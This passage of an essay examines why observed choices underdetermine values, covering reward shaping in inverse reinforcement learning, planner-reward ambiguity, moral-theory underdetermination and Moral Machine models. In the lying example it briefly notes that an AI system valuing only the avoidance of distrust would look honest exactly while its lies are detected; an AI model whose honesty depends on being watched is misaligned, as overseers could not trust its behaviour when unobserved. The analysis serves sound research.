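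Economists explain the randomness in P by assuming that the person always picks the best option but considers things the researcher cannot see. AI researchers often assume instead that the person values some randomness in their own behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that both assumptions lead to the same three equations when the noise is in standard units, so the two explanations are exactly tied. If someone gives one kidney in ten to the patient with less to gain, no record of cases and choices can show whether they had an unrecorded reason each time or chose partly at random.

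### Constants and scale

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any choice, because every option gains equally. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note this for reward models, the neural networks that AI developers train on human comparisons to score an AI system's answers. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so the comparisons don't show whether someone liked both answers or disliked both. In moral choices, a person who picks the lesser of two evils leaves the same record as one who picks the greater of two goods. Their records could differ only if they could also choose neither.

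Multiplying all rewards and the noise by the same number doesn't change any choice either, so someone with strong concerns and erratic judgement can behave exactly like someone with mild concerns and steady judgement. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting the noise to 1, which expresses every reward in units of noise. As with the logistic weights earlier, this doesn't change one person's exchange rates, but two people's numbers are comparable only if their choices are equally noisy.

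Fang and colleagues worked on reward models that estimate a separate noise level for each answer, so they could not set the scale by convention. Instead, they supplemented the comparisons with two absolute judgements of each answer, whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and an answer clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. If its quality follows a bell curve, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale is only as meaningful as those judgements.

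### Shaping

The remaining tie matters most for moral reasons, because it moves value between an act and its consequences. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and define a new reward function

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·E[h(s')] − h(s).

Each action's reward now includes an added β·h for the state it leads to and a subtracted h for the state it leaves. Moving from s₀ to s₁ adds β·h(s₁). The next step subtracts h(s₁), which discounting reduces to β·h(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later step, leaving only −h(s₀). That term depends on where the person started and not on what they did, so the behaviour stays the same. Ng and colleagues described this in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. When β is below 1, adding a constant b to every reward is a special case, with h equal to −b/(1 − β) in every state.

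In a known world, with a known discount factor and fixed noise, shaping is the whole ambiguity. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021), and the proof is short. Suppose r₁ and r₂ produce the same behaviour. Since P(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)), the difference Q − V must be the same under both. Therefore Q₁ − Q₂ = V₁ − V₂, which depends only on the state. Call this difference h. The first equation of the model gives r = Q − β·E[V(s')], and subtracting one version from the other gives

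r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = β·E[h(s')] − h(s).

So r₂ is a shaped version of r₁, with one free number for each state. A world of 100 states with three actions each has 300 unknown rewards. The behaviour provides only 200 independent probabilities, because the three in each state must add up to 1. The 100 numbers it leaves undetermined are the values of h.

One member of the tied set is peculiar. If h = V, the new reward is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the logarithm of P(a|s). Under this reward function a person values each action according to how often they take it, and the future is worth nothing to them because V_h is zero in every state. Someone who weighs every later consequence can therefore behave exactly like someone who weighs none and attaches the right value to each act. (Whole moral theories can stand in this relation, as the next section explains.)

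### Lies that always come to light

Suppose a person can lie or tell the truth. If they lie, other people find out, distrust them for a day and then forget. Let β = 1, so that tomorrow counts as much as today. Under r, the act of lying has a reward of −0.7 and everything else has a reward of 0. Let h be 1 in the state "distrusted" and 0 elsewhere. The reward for lying then becomes −0.7 + 1 = 0.3, and the reward for the day of distrust becomes 0 − 1 = −1.

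| | Under r | Under r_h |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 0 | 0 |
| Lying, in itself | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| A day of distrust | 0 | −1 |
| Lying and the distrust that follows | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Someone with reward r objects to lying itself, while someone with r_h would quite like to lie but dreads the distrust that follows. Both reward functions predict that the person tells the truth 67% of the time. Because lying and distrust always occur together in the data, a million more observations of the same kind would fit both functions equally well.

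With β = 1, the example works only if the distrust eventually ends. If it lasted forever, the person would never pay back the advance, and r_h would predict lying. With β below 1, the two reward functions would tie even if the distrust were permanent.

Now suppose that only a share q of lies are detected. Under r, lying is still worth −0.7, so predicted honesty stays at 67%. Under r_h, lying is worth 0.3 − q, so predicted honesty falls to 55% when half of all lies are detected, to 50% when three in ten are, and to 43% when none are. As long as all its lies were detected, an AI system that pursued r_h would look as honest as one that pursued r. Observing the person's behavior at two detection rates would separate the explanations, and a later section covers evidence of that kind.

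The predictions diverge because the 0.3 for lying still includes the advance on a day of distrust that no longer follows. If the advance depended on the state that actually came next, it would disappear along with the distrust, and the two reward functions would still make the same predictions. But the researcher has written the reward as a table of states and actions, with entries calculated in the old world.

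Rawat and Rust describe a similar result from Fu and colleagues, who disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training it. With one method, the learned reward had encoded facts about the original body, and the robot failed completely. When a method learned the reward separately from the shaping term, the robot developed a new, crawling gait.

### When the chooser may be irrational

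So far we have assumed that the person chooses better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred from behaviour without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

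Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour anyway. The theorem assumes the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching them in new surroundings doesn't help here, although it did with shaping. A person who never lies may value honesty and act on it, value nothing and tell the truth out of habit, or long to lie and systematically do the opposite of what they want. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so does the reversed pair −p and −R, where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative.

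Armstrong and Mindermann give a less contrived example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls instead of folding. If she wants money, she calls because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, she calls because she has judged from his manner that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. Her reasoning is different in each case, but a record of her choices doesn't include it.

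A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones, even though wanting to lie and always failing seems a convoluted account of an honest person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function generates the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. A few extra lines turn that program into one of the absurd pairs, for example by adding "ignore the reward and do this" or "the reward is 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else", so these pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing a sensible pair, as in the lying example, adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

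Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They call this part of the argument a conjecture, and it is the weakest step. A long description may still be the shortest one available. If people really do have goals and imperfect ways of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour may use those goals to produce it. The absurd pairs, which add lines to that program, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

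This objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair, which is at most two minus signs longer, a gap that further observations would not widen. Physicists needn't worry that a double negation could be added to any of their theories, because they use the parts of a theory together and the negations cancel. But a system built to serve a person would use the reward function without the planner. With only one of the two minus signs left, it would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

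Less extreme versions of the problem arise in ordinary moral data. Suppose someone always favours kidney patients from their own town. They may value loyalty, or they may value impartiality and have a bias they would be ashamed of. An allocation system meant to respect people's values and correct their mistakes must treat these two possibilities differently, although both lead to the same choice in every case.

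### What modest assumptions restore

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, which suggests that they share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these assumptions cannot come from behaviour alone, but they hope that with a few of them, enough data might reveal the rest.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman asked people to explain an agent's behaviour in short episodes involving two donut stores and a noodle shop. Nearly all the explanations fitted a model that allows for preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. People cited preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing that a store was open, more readily than inconsistency. This shows that the model's categories resemble those people use, but not that people's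 explanations are correct.

A simpler assumption, and the most common in current work, is that people follow the three equations given earlier and so choose better options more often. This rules out the person who longs to lie and never does, and leaves only the shaped versions of a single reward function. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) goes further and claims that someone who knew a person's behaviour and irrationality could deduce their preferences. That is slightly too optimistic because of shaping. In the lying example, we know the planner completely but still can't tell the reason for honesty.

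Even under the simple assumption, someone who makes the same mistake every time will appear to want the result. Allowing for specific biases avoids this, but the researcher then has to decide in advance which patterns count as mistakes.

Researchers currently add more assumptions to narrow the tied set to a single reward function. According to Rawat and Rust, they usually treat the discount factor as known and assume that people's beliefs about what will happen match what actually happens. They then either give the reward function a simple formula or fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In one of Rawat and Rust's examples, a study of people reading serialised fiction, the anchor was quitting the series, which had a reward of 0. Many AI researchers instead assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Under further conditions, they can then recover the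 reward up to a constant.

In the lying example these assumptions lead to different reasons:

| Added assumption | Lying, in itself | A day of distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor: telling the truth and sitting out a day of distrust are both worth 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| The reward depends only on the state | 0 | −0.7 |

The data are the same in both rows, but the person appears to object to lying under the anchor, and to have no objection to lying but want to avoid distrust under the assumption about states. That assumption rules out from the start that two acts in the same situation could differ in value. It would still allow for an objection to lying if the states recorded whether the person had lied.

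Assumptions about beliefs matter just as much. If the person wrongly thinks that nobody will notice a lie, fear of distrust cannot be what keeps them honest. When researchers know what people want, they can sometimes infer what those people believe. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers could safely assume that servers wanted to win the game, which let them infer what the servers believed about their chances.

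Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because any anchor can reproduce any behaviour in the setting the data came from, but a wrong anchor can give wrong predictions once that setting changes. The table's first row would do so if the person really only feared distrust.

### Conclusions that hold for every tied reward

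Another approach is to leave the tie unbroken and look for what all the tied reward functions have in common, which economists call partial identification. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, in a given world and with a given discount factor, the difference in value between any two policies (rules for what to do in each state) is the same under all of them. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the change cancels when one value is subtracted from another. For example, always lying is worse than never lying by 0.7 under both r and r_h. A researcher can therefore work out how much better one policy is than another by the person's own standards without knowing why. Van der Laan and colleagues do this with the reward function log P(a|s), which comes directly from the observed behaviour.

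The tied reward functions also make the same predictions about what the person would do if some options disappeared. Suppose someone tells the truth 60% of the time, stays silent 30% of the time and lies 10% of the time. If they could no longer stay silent, every tied reward function would predict about 86% truth and 14% lies. This prediction relies on the model's account of noise, which divides the silent cases between truth and lies in proportion to how often the person already chose each. If the person stays silent mainly when the truth would hurt someone, they might lie far more than 14% of the time.

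Tied reward functions generally give different predictions once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. In the lying example, with telling the truth still set at 0, every tied reward function subtracts some amount k for a day of distrust and assigns k − 0.7 to lying itself. If lies were never discovered, the total value of lying would be k − 0.7. Since k could be any number, the prediction could be anything from almost certain honesty to almost certain lying.

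Weak assumptions can narrow this range, though not to a single answer. If distrust is never pleasant, k is at least 0, and if lying is never attractive in itself, k is at most 0.7. Under both assumptions, the person would tell the truth between 50% and 67% of the time if lies never came to light, and between 59% and 67% of the time if half of them did. The assumptions exclude r_h, under which lying gains 0.3. But they are claims about the person's character that the data cannot support, because r_h fits the data perfectly.

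Researchers need more of this for some questions than for others. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that a model of behaviour alone may be enough to predict which routes drivers will take on the present roads. Predicting how drivers would respond to a toll or a closed road requires a reward function that stays valid when conditions change, and a good fit to existing trips doesn't show that it will. They add that a flexible reward function can reflect things that aren't preferences, such as a driver's inability to use a route. The same problem arises in a survey of moral choices if participants overlook an option or misunderstand its consequences.

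All these shared conclusions also depend on the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more. If the reversed reward function −R cannot be ruled out, either of two policies that R ranks differently could be the better one, and the explanations have only the behaviour in common.

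## One verdict, several moral explanations

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they explain verdicts (judgements that an act is right or wrong) instead of choices. Two moral theories can agree on a verdict but disagree about what makes it correct. For example, a utilitarian may hold that a lie is wrong because it causes unhappiness, while a follower of Kant may hold that it is wrong because it uses the listener as a mere tool. A theory's verdicts contain no slips or random noise, so two theories that agree about every case are exactly tied.

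### What matters and how it weighs

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, formalize the problem by separating a theory's verdicts from its explanation of them. A choice context, K, is a situation in which someone has to choose, and [K] is the set of options open to them. The rightness function R gives the set of permissible options, R(K). If someone can tell a painful truth, stay silent or lie, and a theory forbids only the lie, then R(K) = {truth, silence}. If R(K) is empty, every option is wrong and the person faces a moral dilemma. Dietrich and List call a theory's verdicts across all contexts its deontic content ("deontic" means "to do with duty").

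The explanation has two ingredients. One is a function N that lists which properties matter in each context. The other is a weighing relation, ⊵, that compares sets of properties: S ⊵ T means that the properties in S count at least as much in an option's favour as those in T. If N(x,K) stands for the properties of option x that matter in context K, then

R(K) = { x in [K] : N(x,K) ⊵ N(y,K) for every y in [K] }.

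An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every other available option. For a utilitarian, the relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and a larger amount outweighs a smaller one. The weighted sums that researchers fit to kidney choices are the special case in which each property has a number and the numbers are added together. The framework also covers theories in which a property's effect depends on which other properties are present. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, being illegal usually counts against an act, but can count in its favour if the act is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life.

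N and ⊵ together determine the verdicts, but different combinations of N and ⊵ can produce the same verdicts. Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content".

Suppose a hospital ward has ten hours of nursing time a day and must divide all of it between two patients. According to Theory E (for equality), the only thing that matters is the gap between the patients' hours, and a smaller gap is better. According to Theory W (for worse off), the only thing that matters is how many hours the patient with less care receives, and more hours are better.

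| Division of the ten hours | Gap (matters in E) | Smaller share (matters in W) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 and 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 and 1 | 8 | 1 |

Both theories permit only the equal division when all three are available, and only 7 and 3 when the equal division is not. They agree about every other set of divisions because the gap between the shares always equals ten minus twice the smaller share. But they imply different reasons against 9 and 1. In Theory E the problem is how the patients compare with each other, and in Theory W it is how little one of them gets.

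Dietrich and List's own example is ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. In one version, the property that matters depends on who is choosing. It is Ann's welfare when Ann is choosing and Ben's welfare when Ben is. In another version, the same property always matters, namely the welfare of whoever is choosing. Both versions give the same verdicts in every possible context. Dietrich and List prove more generally that any theory in their framework on which different things matter in different contexts gives the same verdicts as some theory on which the same things always matter. The second theory may need properties that refer to the context, as "the chooser's own welfare" does.

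The framework can represent different explanations of a verdict, but it doesn't determine which one is right. *Dietrich and List on reasons*, by Schwarz, makes this objection to Dietrich and List's closely related account of ordinary preferences. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A representation in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the preference as well as one in which only taste matters. Dietrich and List could stipulate that a property is relevant only if it is the person's reason, but then their framework would presuppose an account of reasons instead of supplying one.

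Schwarz also points out that people use the word "reason" both for what someone cares about and for a fact that makes an action a means to it. Someone who carries an umbrella because it is raining cares about staying dry rather than about rain itself, and the rain makes the umbrella useful for that. The people who told Keswani and colleagues that they used a patient's age as a stand-in for life expectancy were giving the second kind of reason.

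### What a ranking of options leaves out

A simpler way to systematise verdicts is to rank all options from best to worst and permit whichever available option ranks highest. Amartya Sen showed in 1993 that some sensible rules don't fit this pattern. A polite guest never takes the largest piece of cake. If the host offers a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the large piece has already gone, the medium piece is now the largest, and only the small one is permissible:

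R({large, medium, small}) = {medium, small}

R({medium, small}) = {small}

No ranking can give both verdicts, because the first requires the medium and small pieces to tie, since both are permissible, and the second requires the small piece to rank above the medium one. Dietrich and List's framework handles the rule because it allows relational properties, which depend on both the option and the context. The relevant property is "being the largest piece on offer", and not having it outweighs having it.

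Another rule they discuss permits any option whose total welfare is at least 80% of that of every alternative. Take three options with totals of 100, 85 and 70. When the choice is between two of them, 100 and 85 are both permissible, as are 85 and 70, but only 100 is permissible when the alternative is 70. No ranking can match these verdicts, because it would have to put 100 level with 85 and 85 level with 70, yet put 100 above 70.

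Describing the options more fully would let a ranking fit these verdicts. "The medium piece when there is a larger one" and "the medium piece when it is the largest" would be different options, and a ranking could rank the first equal to the small piece and the second below the small piece. But once the description of an option includes the whole context, no option occurs in two contexts. A ranking can then fit any rule that always permits something, by putting everything the rule permits above everything it forbids. Such a ranking only restates the rule's verdicts and predicts nothing about a new context.

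Dietrich and List acknowledge that their own framework has a similar weakness. If any property could matter, including "being this option in this context", then for every conceivable set of verdicts, some choice of N and ⊵ would fit. They conclude that one must first decide, at least provisionally, which properties could matter. The designers of a kidney survey make the same decision when they choose which features of the patients to describe, and they cannot base it on the answers they collect.

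### Consequentializing

According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics usually object that it gives the wrong verdicts, for instance by requiring people to break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good. In 1993 the philosopher Jamie Dreier described a way to avoid such objections, which he called consequentializing. The consequentialist counts whatever matters morally in a rival theory among the consequences. If the rival theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence of the act. Like reward shaping, this moves value between an act and its consequences without changing what anyone should do.

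Baumann (2025), in *Going Algorithmic*, explains that the recipe requires two unusual steps. The first is to count as a consequence everything that would be true if the act were performed, not just its later effects. One consequence of lying, then, is that one has lied.

The second move concerns who performs the act. Suppose Paula could enable Robert to keep two promises by breaking one of her own. If all broken promises are equally bad, she should break hers. Many non-consequentialists think she should keep it, because each person is responsible for their own promises. Giving Paula's promise extra weight would not solve the problem, since Robert would then have to break his own promises whenever this helped Paula keep hers. Consequentializers therefore say that outcomes are better or worse relative to a person, and that a broken promise is especially bad relative to the person who breaks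 it.

In 2011, Douglas Portmore formulated the Deontic Equivalence Thesis, which holds that for any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory, there is a consequentialist theory with exactly the same verdicts. Dreier defends almost the same claim. Neither claim means that one version of consequentialism can match every rival, because each rival may need a different counterpart with its own account of which outcomes are good.

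Campbell Brown replied in the same year that consequentializing has limits. A consequentialist theory ranks outcomes, so it can reproduce only verdicts that fit a ranking, and the rule about cake does not. Portmore and Dreier could dismiss such rules as implausible, but Dietrich and List see nothing implausible about ordinary politeness. Ranking outcomes relative to each person doesn't help, because what is polite here depends on the other pieces on offer, not on who is choosing. Consequentialists could widen the notion of a consequence again to include the other pieces, but if they did this for every awkward case, any theory would count as consequentialist.

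The recipe also works in reverse, though less neatly. Benjamin Sachs suggested copying a utilitarian theory's verdicts into a long list of commands ("don't kill Jones"), to which one can then attach a non-consequentialist explanation. Portmore's example starts from Kant's principle that one must treat humanity as an end in itself. A Kantian could insist that people do this exactly when they give equal consideration to everyone's interest in maximising total welfare. The resulting theory gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism but has a Kantian explanation of why they are correct.

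### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit tried to show that rival theories already agree once their defenders have improved them. In *On What Matters* (2011), he compared what he took to be the best versions of three traditions. Each tells people to follow certain principles, but identifies them differently:

- Kantianism: the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- Rule consequentialism: the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
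- Contractualism: the principles that no one could reasonably reject.

*Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) reconstructs Parfit's argument. Everyone has reasons to want the outcome that is best from an impartial point of view, and no other reasons decisively outweigh these. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles that make things go best, so Kantians and rule consequentialists end up with the same principles. These are also very likely to be the principles that no one could reasonably reject, which are the ones contractualists accept. Parfit concluded that the three groups are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

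Parfit's argument depends mostly on its premise about reasons, which critics have attacked. Someone who would have to sacrifice their life for the best outcome may seem to have a decisive reason not to will that outcome. Philosophers from all three traditions have also complained that Parfit misrepresents their views. Baumann grants that the theories converge but asks why their different justifications shouldn't matter. If an act is right because everyone could will the principle behind it, then the good results of accepting the principle are not what makes the act right, even if the two always go together.

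Parfit hoped that convergence would answer people who infer from persistent moral disagreement that there are no moral truths. Baumann objected in 2022 that agreement among the three theories gives their verdicts no extra support, because at most one of the theories can be true and support from a false theory is worthless. This objection is too strong, because someone who is confident that one of the three is true, but has no idea which, can be just as confident of any verdict that all three imply. If the theories implied different verdicts, that person would have to be less sure. Convergence can therefore support a verdict even though it does not help us choose an explanation.

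### Do the explanations really differ?

In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann compares these results with a problem in the philosophy of science. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine argued that incompatible scientific theories can account equally well for all the evidence, so the evidence cannot settle what the world is like behind the observations. In Baumann's analogy, judgements about particular cases correspond to observations, and claims about what makes acts right correspond to theory. Dietrich and List drew the same comparison independently. The analogy requires only that moral judgements relate to the theories that explain them much as observations relate to scientific theories, not that they be as trustworthy as observations. It also doesn't depend on people disagreeing about cases or having vague intuitions, since the theories remain tied even when everyone agrees.

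Some philosophers have instead concluded that if consequentializing works, everyone is really a consequentialist. Brown replied that if he hires someone to paint his red house blue, and they build a blue replica next to it instead, his own house is still red. In the same way, constructing a consequentialist copy of a theory doesn't change the original. Brown thought that success would make consequentialism empty, because a tradition that can accommodate any verdict rules nothing out. But the reverse recipe would then make everyone a Kantian as well, or make Kantianism equally empty. Both readings depend on treating a moral theory as only a device for producing verdicts.

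Dreier openly defends that view of moral theories, holding that "nothing but extension matters in a moral view", where a theory's extension is its set of verdicts. On this account, a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and a person who reports a temperature as 100 °C does not disagree with one who reports it as 212 °F. His argument rests on a suspicion that calling an outcome good conveys little or nothing beyond what it implies about how to choose. If he is right, someone who calls a broken promise a bad outcome and someone who calls breaking it wrong in itself have said the same thing, provided they draw the same conclusions about what to do.

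Portmore replies that "moral theories are in the business of specifying what makes acts right". Baumann adds that explanations have a direction. Suppose that an act treats people as ends in themselves exactly when it has the best outcome. The Kantian still thinks the act is right because of how it treats people, and the consequentialist thinks it is right because of its outcome. Two properties can therefore occur together in every possible case without both explaining why an act is right.

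Dreier can also consequentialize the explanation, by changing "wrong because it shows disrespect" to "wrong because having shown disrespect is part of the bad outcome". An example from S. Andrew Schroeder suggests that this rewording loses part of the original explanation. Frances Kamm explains the ban on harming people by their inviolability, a moral status that rules out certain ways of treating them. No act can increase or remove this status, since people still have it when others violate their rights. A consequentialist counterpart can count each violation as bad, but it then explains the ban by what has happened to people rather than by their status.

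The example doesn't refute Dreier, who can insist that the extra content makes no difference to anything that matters. Baumann accepts that Dreier may be right and argues only that the burden of proof is on him. The deflationary view is most convincing when one side has stretched the meanings of its terms to fit, as consequentializers do with "consequence" and "good", and the two versions of egoism may well differ only in notation. It is much less plausible for utilitarianism and the Kantian theory built to give the same verdicts, because the utilitarian uses "outcome" in its everyday sense and the Kantian explanation is a standard one.

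Even if Dreier is right about theories, people who make the same choices may have different reasons. One person may keep a promise out of loyalty to a friend, and another because they can't bear the thought of having broken their word. They differ psychologically, whether or not moral philosophers need two theories to describe what they ought to do.

### Actual cases and all possible cases

Some of these ties hold only because of the cases that happen to arise. Theories E and W agree as long as there are exactly ten hours to divide. Suppose the ward can either keep its usual equal division, 5 and 5, or accept a new contract that would provide fifteen hours, split 9 and 6. Theory E permits only the equal division, because it leaves no gap, while Theory W permits only the new contract, because the patient with less care gets six hours instead of five. Anyone with a firm judgement about this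 conflict case has a reason to reject one of the theories. Kyle Stanford has argued that new evidence broke many such ties in the history of science, although new ones kept arising.

Consequentializing produces ties that are harder to break. The consequentialist counterpart includes every feature that is morally relevant in the original theory and gives it a matching weight, so the two will agree even about cases nobody has yet imagined. Portmore explicitly claims that they agree in every possible world. If Parfit's argument succeeds, his three theories also share their principles, and therefore their verdicts about any future case.

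The reverse method, copying a utilitarian theory's verdicts into a list of commands, is less secure, as Baumann notes in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*. The list covers only the cases its author has considered, so the theory may have an answer to an unfamiliar question, such as how to treat a conscious machine, when the list has none. General duties to keep promises or avoid harm would extend the list, but their weights may not suit the new case. The author can always add the missing verdict afterwards so that the list matches the theory again. But this is like refitting a model after seeing the test data, and it doesn't support the list, which failed to predict the verdict.

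When moral theories give the same verdict in every possible case, we can't use a thought experiment to choose between them. Critics of consequentialism often point out that it seems to require a surgeon to kill one healthy person and use the organs to save several others. This counts against classical utilitarianism, but a consequentialized theory can forbid the killing by treating it as a sufficiently bad outcome relative to the surgeon. A counterexample can therefore defeat a particular theory without defeating the tradition it belongs to.

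Philosophers must then compare the explanations themselves. Classical utilitarianism is attractively simple, but a consequentialist copy of commonsense morality loses much of this advantage because it has to include everything that commonsense morality considers relevant. Consequentialists also appeal to the idea that it can't be wrong to do what leads to the best outcome. Mark Schroeder finds this compelling when "best" has its ordinary meaning, but says he doesn't understand what "best relative to me" is supposed to mean. Scott Emet adds that a surgeon who refuses to kill because the killing would be especially bad relative to the surgeon seems preoccupied with staying morally clean. A Kantian surgeon would also refuse, but because of the patient's dignity, which seems a better reason.

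Baumann knows of no agreed way to weigh such considerations against each other, and uses this in the 2022 article to argue for scepticism. If even the best moral theory has an equally believable rival with the same verdicts, then one should believe neither. The argument depends on the rival being equally believable, which is a guess, since philosophers don't agree on which theory is best. If Emet's comparison is sound, at least some of the copies are less believable than the originals. Even if the argument succeeds, its sceptical conclusion would apply only to explanations. A person could still know that torturing someone for fun is wrong without knowing which theory correctly explains why.

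## What models fitted to real moral choices show

Rival moral theories can match exactly because philosophers construct them to agree. When models of real people's choices predict about equally well, it is usually because people disagree with one another, contradict themselves and answer a limited number of questions. Such ties have turned up both in the largest data set on moral choices and in small studies that follow one person at a time.

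### The Moral Machine

On the Moral Machine website, visitors see a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and choose which group it should spare. Visitors from more than 200 countries have made about forty million of these decisions. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15.2 million in which the car is empty and both groups are pedestrians. Each group is drawn from 20 kinds of character, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. The car is heading for one group and would have to swerve to spare it. Some dilemmas include a crossing signal, so that one group is crossing legally and the other illegally.

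The simplest models are versions of the logistic formula. The "Utilitarian" model gives each kind of character a weight and adds up the weights on each side. The "Deontological" model ignores who the pedestrians are and applies two penalties, one to a side that the car must swerve to save and one to a side that is crossing illegally. The "Hybrid" model uses both the weights and the penalties. These names are the researchers' interpretation, since a consequentialist who thought it worse for a law-abiding pedestrian to die than a law-breaking one could also use the Hybrid formula.

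Agrawal and colleagues compared these models with a neural network that could combine the same information in almost any way. They fitted every model to 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six added principles | 76.0% |
| Hybrid after three more rounds of additions | 76.8% |
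| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Look-up table (ceiling) | 80.4% |

The look-up table predicts that everyone facing a dilemma will choose what most people chose. No model that uses only the dilemma could do better, so the table's accuracy is a ceiling, but one that is too high because the researchers scored the table on the same answers they used to build it. If only one person answered a dilemma, the table is always right. If three people answered and each had a 70% chance of choosing the same option, the table scores 79% on average, although nobody could predict new answers with more than 70% accuracy. The network may therefore be closer to the true ceiling than the 3.6-point gap suggests.

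The data do rule out some weightings. In an earlier paper on 12.5 million of these decisions, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a model that gave every character the same weight was only 57.1% accurate, compared with 73.2% when the weights could vary. Equal weights did well in Dawes's examples, but here they only compare the number of characters in each group, so they can't predict the choice when both groups are the same size.

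More data also separated some near ties. The network did worse than the simple models on small samples and overtook them only with about 100,000 decisions, over ten times as many as Freedman and colleagues collected in their kidney study. The network still beat the Hybrid on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that penalises each extra parameter, even though it had 3,000-odd parameters and the Hybrid had 22. With millions of decisions, that penalty is tiny compared with even a slight improvement in fit.

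### What a gap of one point can hide

The Hybrid was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the network, but they made opposite predictions in some dilemmas. They disagreed most when the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve to hit an animal crossing legally. In one such dilemma, 30% of 2,541 people let the car kill the person. The network predicted 27% and the Hybrid predicted 70%. In the Hybrid, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference between a human and an animal.

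The earlier paper describes similar cases. In one, a car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could hit a cat instead. 78% of people saved the woman, but the simple model predicted that only 41% would, so a car that followed the model would hit her instead of the cat.

These mistakes barely affect overall accuracy because each dilemma is so rare. The dilemma with 2,541 answers makes up about one decision in 6,000. The formula for the gap between Models G and Y, c(1 − 2e), gives an idea of the scale. If the network always sided with the majority and every conflict case divided people 70 to 30, e would be 0.3. A gap of 1.2 points would then require conflict cases in only 3% of decisions, which is more than 450,000 decisions in this data set.

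### Refining a readable model against the network

Agrawal and colleagues used the network to improve the Hybrid. Researchers usually look for the cases where a model's predictions are furthest from the data and then add whatever seems to be missing. In a very large data set, though, many of the worst mismatches are noise. Write f for the true share of people who would choose an option, g for the readable model's prediction, and y for the observed share, which is f plus noise with variance σ². The average squared mismatch is then

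E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

Only the first term depends on the model. The researchers therefore compared g with the network's prediction. This comparison replaces the noise term with terms for the network's errors, which is an improvement if those terms add up to less than σ². Nobody can check that directly because f is unknown, so the researchers assumed it was true once the network predicted better than the readable model.

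The worst mismatch with the data shows why this was sensible. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people let the car kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, while the network predicted 17%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of people did so. The difference was too large to be chance, so something was probably wrong with the record. A researcher who trusted it might have added a principle in favour of animals.

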